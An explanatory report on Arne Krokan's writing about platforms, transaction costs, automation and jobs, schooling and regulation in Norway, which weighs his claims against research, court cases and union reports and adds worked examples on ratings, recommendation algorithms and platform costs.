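# Arne Krokan on artificial intelligence, automation and the future of work

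## Who is Arne Krokan, and how does he explain technological change?

Arne Krokan is a Norwegian social scientist, author and lecturer who explains to the general public how digital technology changes work, organisations and daily life. He holds a Norwegian doctorate in social science (dr.polit.) and became professor of "technology, communication, organisation and leadership" at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. Most of his writing is about the shift from industrial society to what he calls the digital network society (*digitalt nettsamfunn*). According to the biography published with his 2017 chapter *Digital læring*, he has written a number of books and given several hundred lectures on this shift. *Digital kunnskapsfront*, a 2018 NTNU conference programme, lists him in the Department of Sociology and Political Science. A 2021 biography still describes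 him as a professor, but it is unclear whether he holds the post today.

Krokan's textbook *Den digitale økonomien* ("The digital economy"), published by Cappelen Damm, explains the economics of digital services. In *Deling, plattform, tillit* (2018) ("Sharing, platform, trust"), he applied that economics to the sharing economy. His latest known book, *Homo appiens*, is about private life. Andreas Ervik, who reviewed it in the magazine Forskerforum, summarized its thesis that technology makes life more convenient for each person and more complex for society. The publisher's page gives the year as 2023, but Ervik's review appeared in 2022, so Krokan almost certainly finished the manuscript before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

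Krokan also contributed to three books from the Norwegian Academy of Technological Sciences (NTVA), a learned society. *Teknologien endrer samfunnet* ("Technology changes society", 2017) introduces the technologies and includes his chapter on digital learning. *Det Nye Digitale Norge* ("The new digital Norway"; Rolstadås, Krokan and colleagues, 2019) covers sectors of society. *Den digitale hverdagen* ("Digital everyday life"; Rolstadås, Krokan and colleagues, 2021) discusses what the changes mean for people and includes a chapter he wrote with the philosopher Henrik Syse, *Hvis skolen ikke fantes* ("If school did not exist").

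Apart from the older textbook, the record runs from 2017 to about 2022. It consists of books, chapters and one set of lecture slides, and it deals far more with platforms than with artificial intelligence (AI). Krokan wrote several of the texts with others, so the opinions in them are also those of his co-authors. The record is thinnest for the most recent years. No statement by Krokan on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) has turned up in Khrono or Universitetsavisa, two newspapers that cover Norwegian university life, though there may be some on his blog or in the general press.

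### From steam to digital platforms

The fullest account of his historical scheme is the opening chapter of *Menneske 3.0* ("Human 3.0"), a 2021 book by Krokan, Øien and colleagues. It has eight named authors, including engineers, a philosopher and a scholar of organisations, and they did not indicate who wrote which parts. But the title and the count of three generations both reappear as headings in the table of contents of *Homo appiens*, published by Cappelen Damm, so Krokan evidently adopted the scheme as his own.

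Its central term is the platform, in an unusually wide sense. Krokan and colleagues mean by it an infrastructure for production, communication and social life that is general, in that people can use it for many different tasks. A saw does one thing and so does not qualify; a steam engine does. On this definition they distinguish three generations:

- Steam engines, printing and the railway made the first industrial production possible and transformed transport and the spread of knowledge.
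- Electrification, the telephone and the car let people produce goods and services far from the rivers and other natural resources on which the early factories had depended.
- The present generation combines new forms of energy, communication and transport, and its technologies increasingly merge with one another. Digital platforms belong here.

This count of platform generations does not quite match the more familiar four industrial revolutions, which the same chapter also uses. In that scheme, the computers and industrial robots of the 1970s are a separate stage between electricity and today's apps and connected devices. Krokan and colleagues do not say which generation of platforms those computers belong to.

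The scheme rests on the idea that new infrastructure creates a new coordination problem, and people invent an organisation to solve it. The railway is the best example. Trains running in both directions on a single track have to meet somewhere, and somebody has to decide where and when. Before Norway adopted a common time in 1895, almost every district kept its own. Clocks in Oslo and Drammen were four minutes apart, and those in Oslo and Bergen 22. In the United States, railways divided their lines into geographical zones and assigned responsibility for each. Krokan and colleagues trace hierarchical organisation, which the sociologist Max Weber later described as bureaucracy, to this arrangement. If that is how hierarchies arose, easier coordination could also make them less necessary. Krokan's expectations about firms depend on this inference.

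The railway story oversimplifies history. Krokan himself wrote in 2017 that schools grew up as hierarchies modelled on an old military tradition, so hierarchy existed before railways. His argument would work just as well with the weaker claim that railways spread hierarchy into business because they needed it.

The chapter's main example for the present generation is the smartphone. Before 2007 a person might carry a telephone, an MP3 player, a satellite navigator and a games console. Faster mobile data, better screens and processors, smaller GPS chips and motion sensors then made it possible to combine these in one device that was in effect a full computer. When Apple launched the iPhone, Microsoft's chief executive Steve Ballmer said it had no chance of gaining significant market share. According to the chapter, Nokia's share of the mobile phone market fell from 51% to under 3% within five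 years.

Besides merging the gadgets, Apple opened the phone to outside programmers through the App Store, so they could find their own uses for its parts. Krokan and colleagues tell of Erik Storli, a 20-year-old from Bodø who was working at the supermarket chain Rema when he wrote an app that turned the camera's light into a torch. The app made him a millionaire. Apple later built a torch into the phone itself, which shows how much power the owner of a platform keeps.

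Krokan's clearest and most deterministic account of how technology causes change is about schools. In his 2017 chapter, he asks why children of the same age sit in the same class regardless of what they know. He writes that the blackboard arrived at the start of the nineteenth century and let one teacher show something to a whole group. The size of the board, and of writing that everyone could read, limited the size of the class. The board, books and the teacher's own knowledge were the only resources available. He concludes that the technology of the time caused schools to be organised this way, and that they are still organised this way even though the original cause is gone.

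Yet the same pages give other causes: industry wanted obedient workers, the state decided what children should learn, and national examinations tested whether they had learned it. The blackboard made group teaching practical, but it does not explain why attendance became compulsory or why pupils were grouped by age, when they could equally well have been grouped by skill.

In discussing meat grown from stem cells, however, Krokan and colleagues argue that price and environmental pressure drive the change more than the technology does, citing a forecast by the American think tank RethinkX that such meat will cost a fifth as much as conventional meat in 2030. They make a similar point about the pandemic, which created the pressure for a shift to digital meetings that technology made possible. Norwegian courts, doctors, schools and offices went through this shift in one year, they estimate,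 when it would otherwise have taken more than ten. This position is more defensible than the one on blackboards, and it leaves more room for politics. It also makes dates hard to predict. Krokan and colleagues expect great changes but concede that nobody can know how fast they will come.

### Platforms, transaction costs and network effects

When Krokan writes about the economy, he uses "platform" more narrowly than in his historical scheme, and the rest of this report uses the narrower sense. A platform in this sense is a digital infrastructure where parties other than its owner deal with one another under rules the owner sets. On Airbnb, for example, hosts rent their own flats to travellers, while the company decides how they find each other, how travellers pay and how both sides leave ratings.

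Such services can be cheap to use because they reduce transaction costs, which are the costs, on top of the price itself, of finding a partner, agreeing terms and making sure they are kept. Cappelen Damm's contents list for the textbook names six kinds, and buying a second-hand bicycle involves all of them. The buyer has to look for sellers (search costs), find out what such a bicycle is worth and what condition it is in (information costs), haggle (bargaining costs) and choose between the offers (decision costs). Afterwards the buyer checks whether the bicycle is as promised (evaluation costs) and, if it is not, tries to get the money back (enforcement costs). An online marketplace with search, price comparison, reviews and a payment guarantee reduces nearly all of these costs.

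Krokan's 2018 book starts from the claim that industrial society perfected production by arranging tasks in chains and replacing people with specialised robots that worked faster, more cheaply and with fewer errors. It never did the same for exchange or for how people use the goods they own. In this account, robots that replace workers therefore belong to the industrial past. The new development is that strangers can deal with each other more cheaply, and Krokan infers from this that platforms will gain ground on hierarchical firms.

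The last basic concept, the network effect, explains why platforms tend to grow large. A service has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A messaging app with one user is worthless, but it becomes hard to give up once a person's whole family is on it. The textbook has a section on Metcalfe's law, the usual way to quantify this effect. Among *n* users there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten users can form 45 connections and twenty can form 190. Doubling the users roughly quadruples the connections. The formula overstates a network's value because it counts a link between two strangers who will never write to each other as equal to a link between sisters. Even so, the biggest network has an advantage over a newcomer simply because of its size.

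### Where artificial intelligence enters

Krokan includes AI in a list of changes rather than giving it its own stage in this history. His slide deck *Deling plattform tillit*, which shares its title with the 2018 book, has a slide headed "Technology changes society" that lists sixteen items, with artificial intelligence between blockchain and virtual reality. The list also includes solar power, batteries, biotechnology, robots, 3D printing and "vulnerability", which is not a technology.

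The slide is probably a table of contents, which would explain that odd last entry. The heading is the title of NTVA's 2017 book, in which Krogstie's *Kunstig intelligens* (2017), the chapter on AI, is number 4 and Krokan's own chapter on learning is number 8. The two subjects come third and seventh on the slide, as they would if the book opens with an introduction that the slide omits. If so, AI's one place in sixteen is little evidence of how important Krokan thought it was.

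The deck is undated, but it cannot be older than February 2017, when the study it quotes was published. It probably comes from NTNU's network conference in Oslo on 11 April 2018, where Krokan had a twenty-minute morning slot to speak on the threats and opportunities of digitalisation and a place on a late-afternoon panel about whether to slow down. The university's website hosts his slides alongside *NTNUs innsats for digital transformasjon*, a deck by Foss that bears the conference's name and matches the programme. The 2018 date is still an inference, because Krokan's talk and his slides have different titles.

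The deck gives one worked example under the words "artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning", headed "Election polls in a new way". According to the example, if you see more sedans than pickup trucks on a 15-minute drive through an American city, the city has an 88% chance of voting Democratic at the next presidential election. This sentence comes from *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup* (Gebru, Krause and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted a cheaper and quicker complement to the American Community Survey, a door-to-door survey that costs about $250 million a year and reaches small areas only every few years.

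Gebru and colleagues collected 50 million Street View images from 200 cities. One program found 22 million vehicles in the pictures, or 8% of all the cars in the country. A neural network then sorted them into 2,657 categories by make, model and year, distinguishing even cars that differ only in a tail light. This took two weeks; a human expert spending ten seconds on each image would have needed more than 15 years. The researchers then used ordinary regression to relate the mix of cars in 35 of the cities to census and election data, and used the resulting formula to estimate income, race, education and votes in the other 165. If a city had more pickups than sedans, there was an 82% chance that it had voted Republican.

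The estimates were good but imperfect. Across the 165 cities, the correlation between estimated and actual votes was 0.73, so the cars accounted for about half of the variation. For single precincts, with about a thousand people each, it fell to 0.57. In Gilbert, Arizona, the method classified 58 of 60 precincts correctly, but only two precincts there were Democratic, so calling every precinct Republican would have scored the same. Despite Krokan's heading, the study was not a poll. Google had taken most of the pictures in 2013, and the researchers checked their results against the 2008 election. They showed that AI can turn pictures of ordinary streets into data about the people who live there. They also warned that such methods must not override citizens' reasonable expectations of privacy.

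In his 2017 chapter, Krokan describes how algorithms are used in teaching. A student takes a test, the system assigns material at the student's level, and a new test determines whether the student moves on or gets a different explanation. The system chooses material based on what helped earlier students in the same position, much as Netflix recommends films. Krokan reports that American universities using such systems in mathematics saw fewer dropouts, fewer failures and better grades, though he names no university and gives no figures. He also mentions an American university where one of 18 online teaching assistants turned out to be a robot. As in the car study, the adaptive systems find patterns in large amounts of data and act on them. Unlike the systems that made AI widely discussed after 2022, they do not write or converse.

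By the time of *Homo appiens*, the subject had its own section, "Effects of artificial intelligence and robotisation", which takes up about three pages of a chapter on the complexity of the modern world.

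## What does he expect to happen to jobs, organisations and skills?

In the chapters he wrote for NTVA between 2017 and 2021, Krokan never estimates how many jobs automation will remove. He reasons from cases, many of them historical, which do not all support the same conclusion.

### Machines and jobs

Krokan, Øien and colleagues take their oldest example from the novelist Inge Krokann's account of Norway's change from a farming to an industrial society, in which one mowing machine could do the work of 15 to 20 haymakers. Until then, large farms had kept tenant labourers because they needed so many workers. But machines also created work. Men built the Norwegian railways with hammers, chisels, spades and wheelbarrows, and moved from site to site to find employment. Villages grew up around the stations, and factories employed people who wanted to escape life as tenant labourers. The chapter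 doesn't count the jobs lost or gained, so it shows that machines both replaced and created work, but not that the new jobs made up for the lost ones.

Writing alone in 2017, Krokan was gloomier. Norwegian farms had never produced so much or employed so few people. Robots milked and fed the cows, and in the Netherlands drones scanned the fields for weeds so that a driverless tractor could spray only the affected patches. Haymakers who lost their jobs could go to a factory, but Krokan worried that people who fall behind today will find the alternative jobs disappearing as well. He connected this to the 2015 mathematics exam at the end of lower secondary school, in which the average mark was 2.9 out of 6 and 42% of pupils got one of the two lowest marks. He doubted that these pupils could understand what a consumer loan at 15% interest would mean for them, and thought they would probably struggle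 to contribute to the economy.

Krokan says more about journalists and teachers than about other occupations. Norwegian newspapers printed their first football report written by an algorithm in spring 2016, and according to Krokan readers cannot tell such texts from those written by journalists. He added that algorithms were already better than people at judging whether two pictures show the same person. From this he concluded that schools would fairly soon have AI-made teaching materials, and perhaps AI "teachers" (his quotation marks), with texts adapted to what each pupil can understand. He also asked why schools should teach languages at all, since a small earpiece could already translate between French and English.

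The inference was weak when he made it. Turning a list of goals and minutes into a match report is much simpler than explaining fractions to a child who is stuck. But he was right about the materials, since generative AI now writes explanations at any level of difficulty for anyone who asks. His remark about teachers is harder to judge, because he did not specify which parts of the job a machine would do. He was more definite about the experts who check the quality of digital teaching materials. He wrote that adaptive learning systems would make these experts unnecessary by dropping material that leads to poor results and promoting material that works. But the systems can select only for what their tests measure, and somebody has to decide what to test.

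Much of the public argument about robots in those years went back to a 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that nearly half of American jobs were at high risk of automation. In *Robots as co-workers* (also published in Norwegian, as *Roboter som samarbeidspartnere*, by his employer, the Norwegian research institute SINTEF), Torvatn (2018) counted them among the "technology pessimists". He agreed that automation was coming, but objected that an occupation consists of several tasks. When a machine takes over one of them, sometimes a dangerous one, the employee can spend the time on the others.

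Estimates of how many jobs are at risk from automation depend heavily on how closely a study examines the tasks within each job. NTVA's *Skaper digitalisering økt ulikhet* ("Does digitalisation create more inequality?") summarises later OECD analyses that examined these tasks in more detail. They put about 6% of Norwegian jobs at high risk, against 33% in Slovakia. A Norwegian government table gives 5.7% for Norway, plus another 25.7% of jobs with a significant risk that the tasks will change. The same table puts 10.2% of jobs in the United States at high risk, whereas Frey and Osborne had estimated nearly half, so most of the difference comes from the method. Norway's figure is low partly because Norwegian firms had already automated more than firms in many other countries, which left fewer routine jobs to lose. The OECD study dates from 2018, before software could write and program on request,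 so it is a poor guide to office work today.

Counting tasks is not enough to predict what happens to jobs either. Suppose ten caseworkers each spend 30% of their day writing letters, and software takes over the letters. The occupation survives whether the office keeps all ten and has them do more of their other work, or maintains its output with seven and cuts three jobs.

Krokan's own cases fit the task view quite well. One example in the 2021 chapter is the industrial robots of the 1970s, which took over "selected tasks" such as painting. In the foreword to the same book, Rolstadås and colleagues observe that bank customers now do for themselves what clerks once did. Customers do this part of the work unpaid. Rolstadås and colleagues also observe that letters are disappearing while parcels are increasing.

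Developments in the Norwegian labour market so far partly support Krokan. Kompetansebehovsutvalget, the national committee on skill needs, has proposed as a working claim that in the short run digital technology will mainly create new or altered tasks, not reduce the need for labour. In a fuller report, the committee says that up to about 2000 the shares of high-skill and low-skill jobs both grew while the middle shrank, partly because of automation. Over the past 20 years the high-skill share has kept growing, but the number of low-skill jobs has not. This is consistent with Krokan's remark about vanishing alternatives, in that simple jobs have not multiplied to absorb the people machines replace, but it does not show that such jobs have disappeared.

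The evidence on generative AI is thinner. Vigtel (2025), in *Potensielle effekter på sysselsetting av økt bruk av generativ kunstig intelligens*, a note for Statistics Norway, examines potential effects on employment rather than counting jobs that employers have cut. SINTEF's *Kunstig intelligens i kunnskapsarbeid og samspillet med den norske modellen* (2025) distinguishes automation from augmentation, in which technology supports the person doing the work. Krokan's examples from 2017 include both. Robots milk cows without a milker, while adaptive learning systems show teachers exactly what each pupil has and has not mastered, which makes it easier to step in.

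### Platforms as a third way to organise work

In his thinking about work, as in his 2018 book *Deling, plattform, tillit*, Krokan gives more weight to how cheaply strangers can now deal with one another than to robots. His argument starts from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why firms exist when an owner could in principle buy each piece of work from whoever offered the best terms that day. Coase's answer was that using a market has its own costs. Employees agree in advance to follow instructions, so the owner does not have to negotiate with them every day. A firm therefore grows as long as it can organise one more task more cheaply than it could buy it.

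Krokan (2017) builds on this in his chapter on platforms in *Teknologien endrer samfunnet*. He writes that markets are flexible, but buyer and seller must negotiate price and terms each time. Firms have lower transaction costs but are less flexible, because they employ people with skills for particular tasks and struggle when a job needs other skills. Platforms are a third way to organise work. They are as flexible as markets, and their transaction costs may be even lower than those of firms.

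Krokan argues that trust replaces contracts. In industrial society, he says, people had to build trust through personal acquaintance or rely on an institution such as a bank. On platforms, much of this trust comes from ratings, which let strangers learn from other people's experience. He cites Paul Resnick of the University of Michigan, who found that eBay sellers with a good reputation got prices 8% higher on average than newcomers.

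An invented example shows the logic. An office needs a thorough clean, and the cleaning itself costs 1,000 kroner however the manager arranges it.

| Cost in kroner | Market | Firm | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cleaning itself | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Finding a cleaner and agreeing terms | 200 | 0 | 30 |
| Checking the work and settling disputes | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Supervision and idle time | 0 | 100 | 0 |
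| Platform's fee | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| **Total** | **1,300** | **1,150** | **1,130** |

Without the platform, the manager employs a cleaner, because 1,150 is less than 1,300, but with it the manager orders the job through an app. If many tasks are like this one, firms will employ fewer people, which is roughly what Krokan expects. He wrote that platforms would take over a growing share of the tasks that firms and markets now handle, and that this would perhaps end industrial society's organisations as we know them.

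The saving in the example is only 20 kroner. If one platform job in fifty goes wrong in a way that an employee's work would not, and costs 1,000 kroner to redo, the average job costs 20 kroner more and the saving disappears. An employee also learns the building, gets faster and may report a leaking pipe that nobody asked about. A firm has a reason to train somebody who will stay. *Løsarbeid i plattformøkonomien* (2026), a paper by Norway's large trade union confederation, LO, claims that platform companies, by contrast, profit more from replacing workers than from developing them.

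A low price can also mean that someone else bears costs. In *Wolt anklages for å sno seg unna ansvar*, Hestenes (2026) reported on a new scheme at the food delivery company Wolt. Couriers who want a substitute must find one themselves, check that the person has the right to live and work in Norway, and take responsibility if something goes wrong. Searching and checking are transaction costs in Krokan's sense. With this scheme, Wolt has moved them to the courier, and they do not show up in what the customer pays.

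Cheaper coordination does not necessarily favour small units either. Coase himself pointed out in 1937 that the telephone tended to make firms larger by making it easier to direct people at a distance. Apple, Google and Facebook, three of Krokan's leading platform owners, are very large companies with ordinary employees and managers.

In Norway, the shift has been modest so far. LO takes its figures from *Plattformmediert arbeid i Norge* (Alsos, Huseby and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research institute Fafo based on earlier research and interviews, including with platform companies. The number of these companies in Norway rose from 51 in 2017 to 71 in 2024, but relatively few people earn their main income from platform work. Even LO, which has reason to stress the problem, calls gig work (work in single assignments) a very small part of the economy. Platforms have affected how Norwegians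 rent out flats and read the news far more than who employs them.

### Platform workers and unions

Platforms also use the ratings that create trust to discipline the people who work through them. Krokan reports that Uber and Lyft suspend drivers whose average falls below 4.7 on a scale from one to five, a mechanism he calls strict. A driver who gets five stars from 69 passengers and four from 31 averages 4.69, and so can lose work even if no passenger was dissatisfied. The 2017 chapter presents this mainly as an advantage of the platforms, since it weeds out bad service. LO adds that, for drivers, a low score can lead to fewer assignments or exclusion, with no explanation and no way to appeal, and that turning down too many jobs can have the same result.

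Krokan expects this development to weaken unions. He writes that they are "naturally enough" against it because it turns all workers into self-employed traders and dissolves the unions' traditional base of power. In the 2021 chapter, Krokan and colleagues trace that base to factory workers, who lived and worked close together, unlike tenants on scattered farms, and so could found unions. The Norwegian model, in which strong unions and organised employers cooperate with the state, rests on these unions. Krokan and colleagues argue that Uber, Upwork and Airbnb now test the model by insisting that they are only infrastructure, and that work is returning to a pre-industrial pattern in which people come when called. The tone is more worried than in 2017, but this may reflect the views of Monica Rolfsen, one of the eight co-authors and a specialist on the Norwegian model, as much as Krokan's.

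The couriers at Foodora, another food delivery company, are a counterexample to the claim that platforms dissolve union power. In 2019 they organised, went on strike and won a collective agreement. But by LO's account, Foodora has since moved part of its business to self-employed couriers who invoice through third companies and are not covered by the agreement.

At Wolt, the dispute is about whether the couriers are employees at all. Three of them sued for permanent positions. Oslo District Court ruled for them in 2025, giving weight to how closely the app controlled their work, and Wolt then began to offer about 20 hourly-paid jobs in the city. The court of appeal reached the opposite conclusion, and in mid-November 2026 the case was before the Supreme Court, as Slørdal (2026) reported in *Et tap her vil sette oss 100 år tilbake i tid* ("A loss here will set us back 100 years"). That headline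 is close to the comparison in the 2021 chapter. A lawyer for LO told Sæbø (2026), in *Nå faller dommen*, that the case could open the gates to a new working life. A platform's effect on unions therefore depends partly on the courts, whereas Krokan's 2017 account attributes it almost entirely to low transaction costs.

### Redesigning work

Krokan advises organisations to change the work itself when they adopt new tools. Krokan and colleagues draw this lesson from the pandemic. Offices that moved their meetings to Teams or Zoom had only replaced the meeting room, while those that began writing together in a shared document had changed their routine and no longer sent attachments back and forth. Courts held trials lasting several days with the judge, the lawyers and the accused in different places. Google, Facebook and Telenor announced that staff could work from home permanently, on the grounds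 that this often raised productivity and reduced sick leave. One exceptional year is a short period on which to base that conclusion, and the chapter gives no figures to support it.

Krokan and colleagues use Kodak and Nokia as warnings. Kodak invented the digital camera but went bankrupt because it underestimated the transition. Nokia was among the first to put a camera in a phone, but was too slow to adopt the business models that apps made possible. Instagram, with 13 employees, came to dominate photo sharing. Kodak and Nokia both had the technology, which supports the claim that organisation was the obstacle. But Krokan and colleagues picked two famous failures in hindsight, and the chapter does not include firms that reorganised early for a technology that came to nothing. Counting only Instagram's 13 employees is also slightly unfair, since Instagram relied on phones and networks that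 other companies' workers had built.

The chapter forecasts that the hierarchy will give way to networks whose members compete one moment and cooperate the next on a task too large for any one of them. People in such a network need to be able to work with strangers, which links Krokan's view of organisations to his view of education.

### Skills and schools

Krokan lists the ability to learn first. He argues that knowing where to find a fact matters more than remembering it, and recalls little Marius in Alexander Kielland's novel *Gift* (1883), who had to memorise towns in Belgium. He thinks pupils should instead learn to judge what is true, solve problems, create things with digital tools and cooperate. He reports that researchers at Harvard recommended studying the game *World of Warcraft* to see what working life would become, because players coordinate with people of other ages and languages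 and develop leadership skills. He also recognises that cooperation is hard. Writing together in one document is technically simple, but pupils who spell badly may not want the others to watch.

His mathematics example fits this programme badly. The 42% with low marks cannot look up whether a loan is a bad idea unless they already understand percentages well enough to ask. People need some prior knowledge both to find facts and to judge them, and Krokan's alarm about the exam suggests that he knows this.

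He would replace the school class with something like a guild, in which pupils of different ages learn together at their own pace, as players do in games. Some would get very far, while others might not reach the official targets. He accepts this because he thinks the present school also fails many pupils. According to the education minister of the time, one in five left compulsory school unable to make practical use of what they read.

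He took the idea further with Henrik Syse in 2021. Krokan and Syse describe an experiment that Sugata Mitra began in New Delhi in 1999. Mitra set up a computer for children who seemed not to go to school, placing it behind a wall with the screen visible through a hole and the keyboard and mouse on the outside. Within hours the children could open folders and download games, in a language they did not know. Mitra developed this into a method in which children choose a question, such as why there are seasons, spend most of their time looking for answers online and then present what they have found. Krokan and Syse say, with a capitalised yes, that children can learn entirely on their own, given the right resources, even subjects as complex as microbiology.

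The story does not support so strong a claim. A child learning to use a mouse gets instant feedback but may never notice a wrong idea about bacteria. Krokan and Syse come close to conceding this later in the chapter, when they say the main weakness of learning from friends is how competent those friends are. They mention falsehoods, harassment and indoctrination, and ask whether such learning needs quality control and some agreement in society about what to teach. Schools and teachers now perform those tasks.

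In 2017 Krokan wrote that most of the school system he criticised would be different within 5 to 10 years, or by 2027 at the latest, though "some would say" 10 to 20. He reasoned that children who had grown up with tablets would fill the classrooms and new technology would "trump" old culture. Schools had been slow to change, he wrote, because many people do not like change. He was counting on the pupils' habits to overcome that resistance, but pupils do not decide how schools are organised. Four years later, he and his co-authors found that screens had replaced some of the paper, but that schools were still organised much as they were 200 years ago, a similarity they found striking.

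## How does he weigh benefits against risks, and what does he say about regulation?

In *Homo appiens*, Krokan writes about private life as well as work, learning and money. The title refers to a new human species, the "app human". The telephone, once at the social centre of the home, is now a small computer that the app human carries around. Andreas Ervik, reviewing the book for Forskerforum (2022), found it more balanced than most criticism of mobile phones. Krokan welcomes everything that apps simplify, but warns that they also manipulate people, without their noticing, into spending more and more time on them.

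The book's thesis is that each person's life becomes more convenient while society becomes more complex. In an invented example, a bus passenger who used to pay with coins now taps a phone. This is quicker, so passengers have a good reason to switch, but they then depend on a system none of them can repair. The payment works only if the phone, the mobile network, the ticket app, the bank and the identity check all work. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the passenger can buy a ticket 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995). One such service would be down for about 9 hours a year, while a system that needs all five would be down for about 44.

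Ervik calls the argument simple and elegant, but it is so general that almost any new technology could fit it. Life also does not become more convenient for everyone. Someone who cannot use the ticket app, for example, still has to deal with the complexity but does not get the convenience. The 2021 book by Rolstadås and colleagues has a chapter on digital exclusion in Norway.

Ervik particularly likes Krokan's comparison of platforms with traditional mass media. Both sell people's attention to advertisers. A newspaper has to produce the articles that attract readers, whereas a platform's users produce the content themselves, which also engages them far more.

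Ervik's main criticism of Krokan is political. According to Forskerforum, Krokan suggests that new technology and new ways of working may help where politics fails to find good or fast enough solutions, and he proposes better digital skills as a remedy. Ervik replies that skills cannot be the whole answer when technology makes the distribution of resources drastically worse. He has a point, since a courier who understands the delivery app perfectly still earns the same for each delivery.

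Ervik finds an alternative in one of the book's examples. As late as the 1950s, the Norwegian state set rates that limited the profits of clothing makers and shops. Krokan argues that many people still think in models from farming and industry that no longer fit. Ervik answers that the book could use more reminders of seemingly outdated ways of governing, such as these profit limits. Ervik does not explain how a profit limit would work for a foreign-owned platform. The publisher's page for Krokan's book quotes Ervik's praise but not his criticism.

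### Gains and harms

Krokan gave more concrete examples in his 2017 chapter on platforms. The table sets the gains he names there beside the harms.

| Area | Gains | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | Owners earn money from empty rooms, and travellers can choose anything from a flat to an igloo | Landlords switch to short lets, and tenants have to move further from the centre |
| Transport | People can hire a van or a sports car for a weekend, and a ride arrives when they expect it | Taxi companies lose customers, and their licences lose value |
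| News and social media | Each reader gets more interesting material | An algorithm chooses what people see, and newspapers may become superfluous |
| Conduct | The owner of the platform removes poor or dishonest offers | One set of rules applies worldwide, whatever the local culture |

The first gain is better use of things people already own. Most people own a car to have it available when they want it. If hiring one from a neighbour through a service such as Nabobil is easy and insured, they have less reason to own one. Krokan adds that access through a platform costs less than ownership.

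A service that costs less than owning can still cost more than the older service it competes with. Krokan reports that guests in New York paid on average 25% more for an Airbnb than for a hotel room. The comparison may be misleading, because a flat for a family of four replaces two hotel rooms. He also notes that hotels cut their prices in response, which helped travellers who never used Airbnb.

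Krokan openly identifies the winners as people who can earn money from something they do not fully use, and the losers as those who lose traditional jobs. He does not try to weigh the gains against the losses. Only people with a spare room can earn money from one, and the tenant who has to move further out usually has nothing to rent out. The distribution problem that Ervik raised in 2022 was therefore already visible in Krokan's own example five years earlier.

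Krokan criticises the platforms more directly for their global rules. He writes that Facebook wants to offend nobody, so it removes pictures of breastfeeding mothers that Norwegian newspapers would print, as well as material that religious groups find offensive. He concludes that a global platform cannot accommodate large cultural differences. The breastfeeding example was somewhat dated, since Facebook's written rules had allowed such pictures since 2015. A dispute in September 2016 illustrates his point better. Facebook deleted the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam when Norwegians, including the prime minister, posted it. It restored the picture after the newspaper Aftenposten protested on its front page. An ordinary user without the support of a national newspaper and a head of government could not expect the same response.

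### How a recommendation algorithm filters

Krokan describes two algorithms. The first, collaborative filtering, is how Amazon and Netflix recommend books and films. It finds people who resemble the user and recommends things they have chosen that the user has not.

Suppose Kari has watched films A, B and C, Ola has watched A, B, C and D, and Nina has watched A and E. Kari shares three films with Ola and one with Nina, so a simple system gives D three points and E one, and puts D at the top of Kari's screen. If she watches it, she and Ola will have four films in common, so his next choice will get four points, while E still has one. Kari never rejected E, but each choice she makes pushes it further down a list she probably won't read to the end.

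The same method can also broaden someone's taste, since D may be a kind of film that Kari would never have searched for. Krokan reports that about 75% of the films people watch on Netflix come from such recommendations, which he takes as a sign that they work very well. But the recommendations fill most of the screen, so their placement explains part of that figure. Some viewers would also have found the same films anyway.

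The second algorithm, EdgeRank, decided the order of posts on Facebook. Krokan lists three factors:

- Affinity is how often the user has liked, watched or commented on material from the same person.
- Weight depends on the type of post, with videos and pictures counting more than text.
- Time favours new posts over old ones.

The usual version of the formula multiplies affinity, weight and a time factor. Suppose a friend's video has affinity 0.6, weight 3 and a time factor of 0.5, so it scores 0.9. A cousin's new text post has affinity 0.4, weight 1 and a time factor of 1, so it scores 0.4. The user watches the video and scrolls past the cousin's post. Affinity then rises to, say, 0.8 for the friend and falls to 0.2 for the cousin. The next time they post similar things, the scores are 1.2 and 0.2. In one evening, the friend's score has gone from about twice the cousin's to six times it,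 and before long the cousin's posts disappear from the feed.

Krokan also cites American research which found that people are influenced by their friends, their friends' friends and the friends of those friends, and says Facebook uses this by showing people what their friends like. But friends also resemble each other from the start, so a shared taste does not prove that one influenced the other. His account was already a simplification in 2017, because Facebook had replaced the three-factor formula some years earlier with machine learning that used far more signals. Both systems have the same feedback loop. Krokan remarks that someone who likes everything will end up liking nothing, and gives the example of an American who pressed "like" on everything for two days, until his feed became useless.

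Newspaper editors also choose what people read, but all their subscribers get the same front page and can argue about it, while nobody else sees Kari's feed. Krokan worried more about the effect on newspapers. In 2015 Facebook launched Instant Articles, which let publishers post articles directly on the platform. He described its aim as the perfect personal newspaper for everyone in the world, and called it a great threat to traditional media because more than three in four readers already found newspaper articles through social media. Facebook's owner, Meta, closed Instant Articles in 2023. Krokan did not mention the danger that newspapers were depending on a partner that could lose interest in news.

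### Taxis, holiday flats and the question of rules

The taxi trade is Krokan's main example of regulation. In 2017, Norwegian taxis needed a licence and had to belong to a dispatch centre. Krokan found it hard to imagine that the trade, regulated this way, would still exist in ten years.

Krokan compares traditional taxis, which keep prices fixed and let waiting times vary, with Uber, which does the reverse. If a hundred people want a ride after a concert and there are only forty cars, fixed prices leave sixty people waiting. Uber raises the price, so some people take the bus and more drivers come out for the higher fare. Krokan concludes that the market works better this way, provided that passengers are willing to pay more at busy times. Those who cannot afford the higher fare may disagree, since a place in a queue does not depend on income.

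He also cites the price of a New York taxi licence, which rose from $600,000 in 2010 to about a million dollars in 2013 and then fell by more than half. The figures can support opposite arguments. A licence could cost a million dollars only because the city limited the number of taxis, so the old rules benefited licence holders greatly at the expense of passengers and would-be drivers. But many drivers had borrowed heavily to buy a licence, and they still had the debt when the price fell.

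Krokan treats Airbnb differently. He explains that short lets push tenants out of city centres, and that New York, San Francisco and other cities have "therefore" moved to cap how many nights owners can rent out their homes. He raises no objection to the caps, but he does not say whether they work or whether Norwegian cities should copy them.

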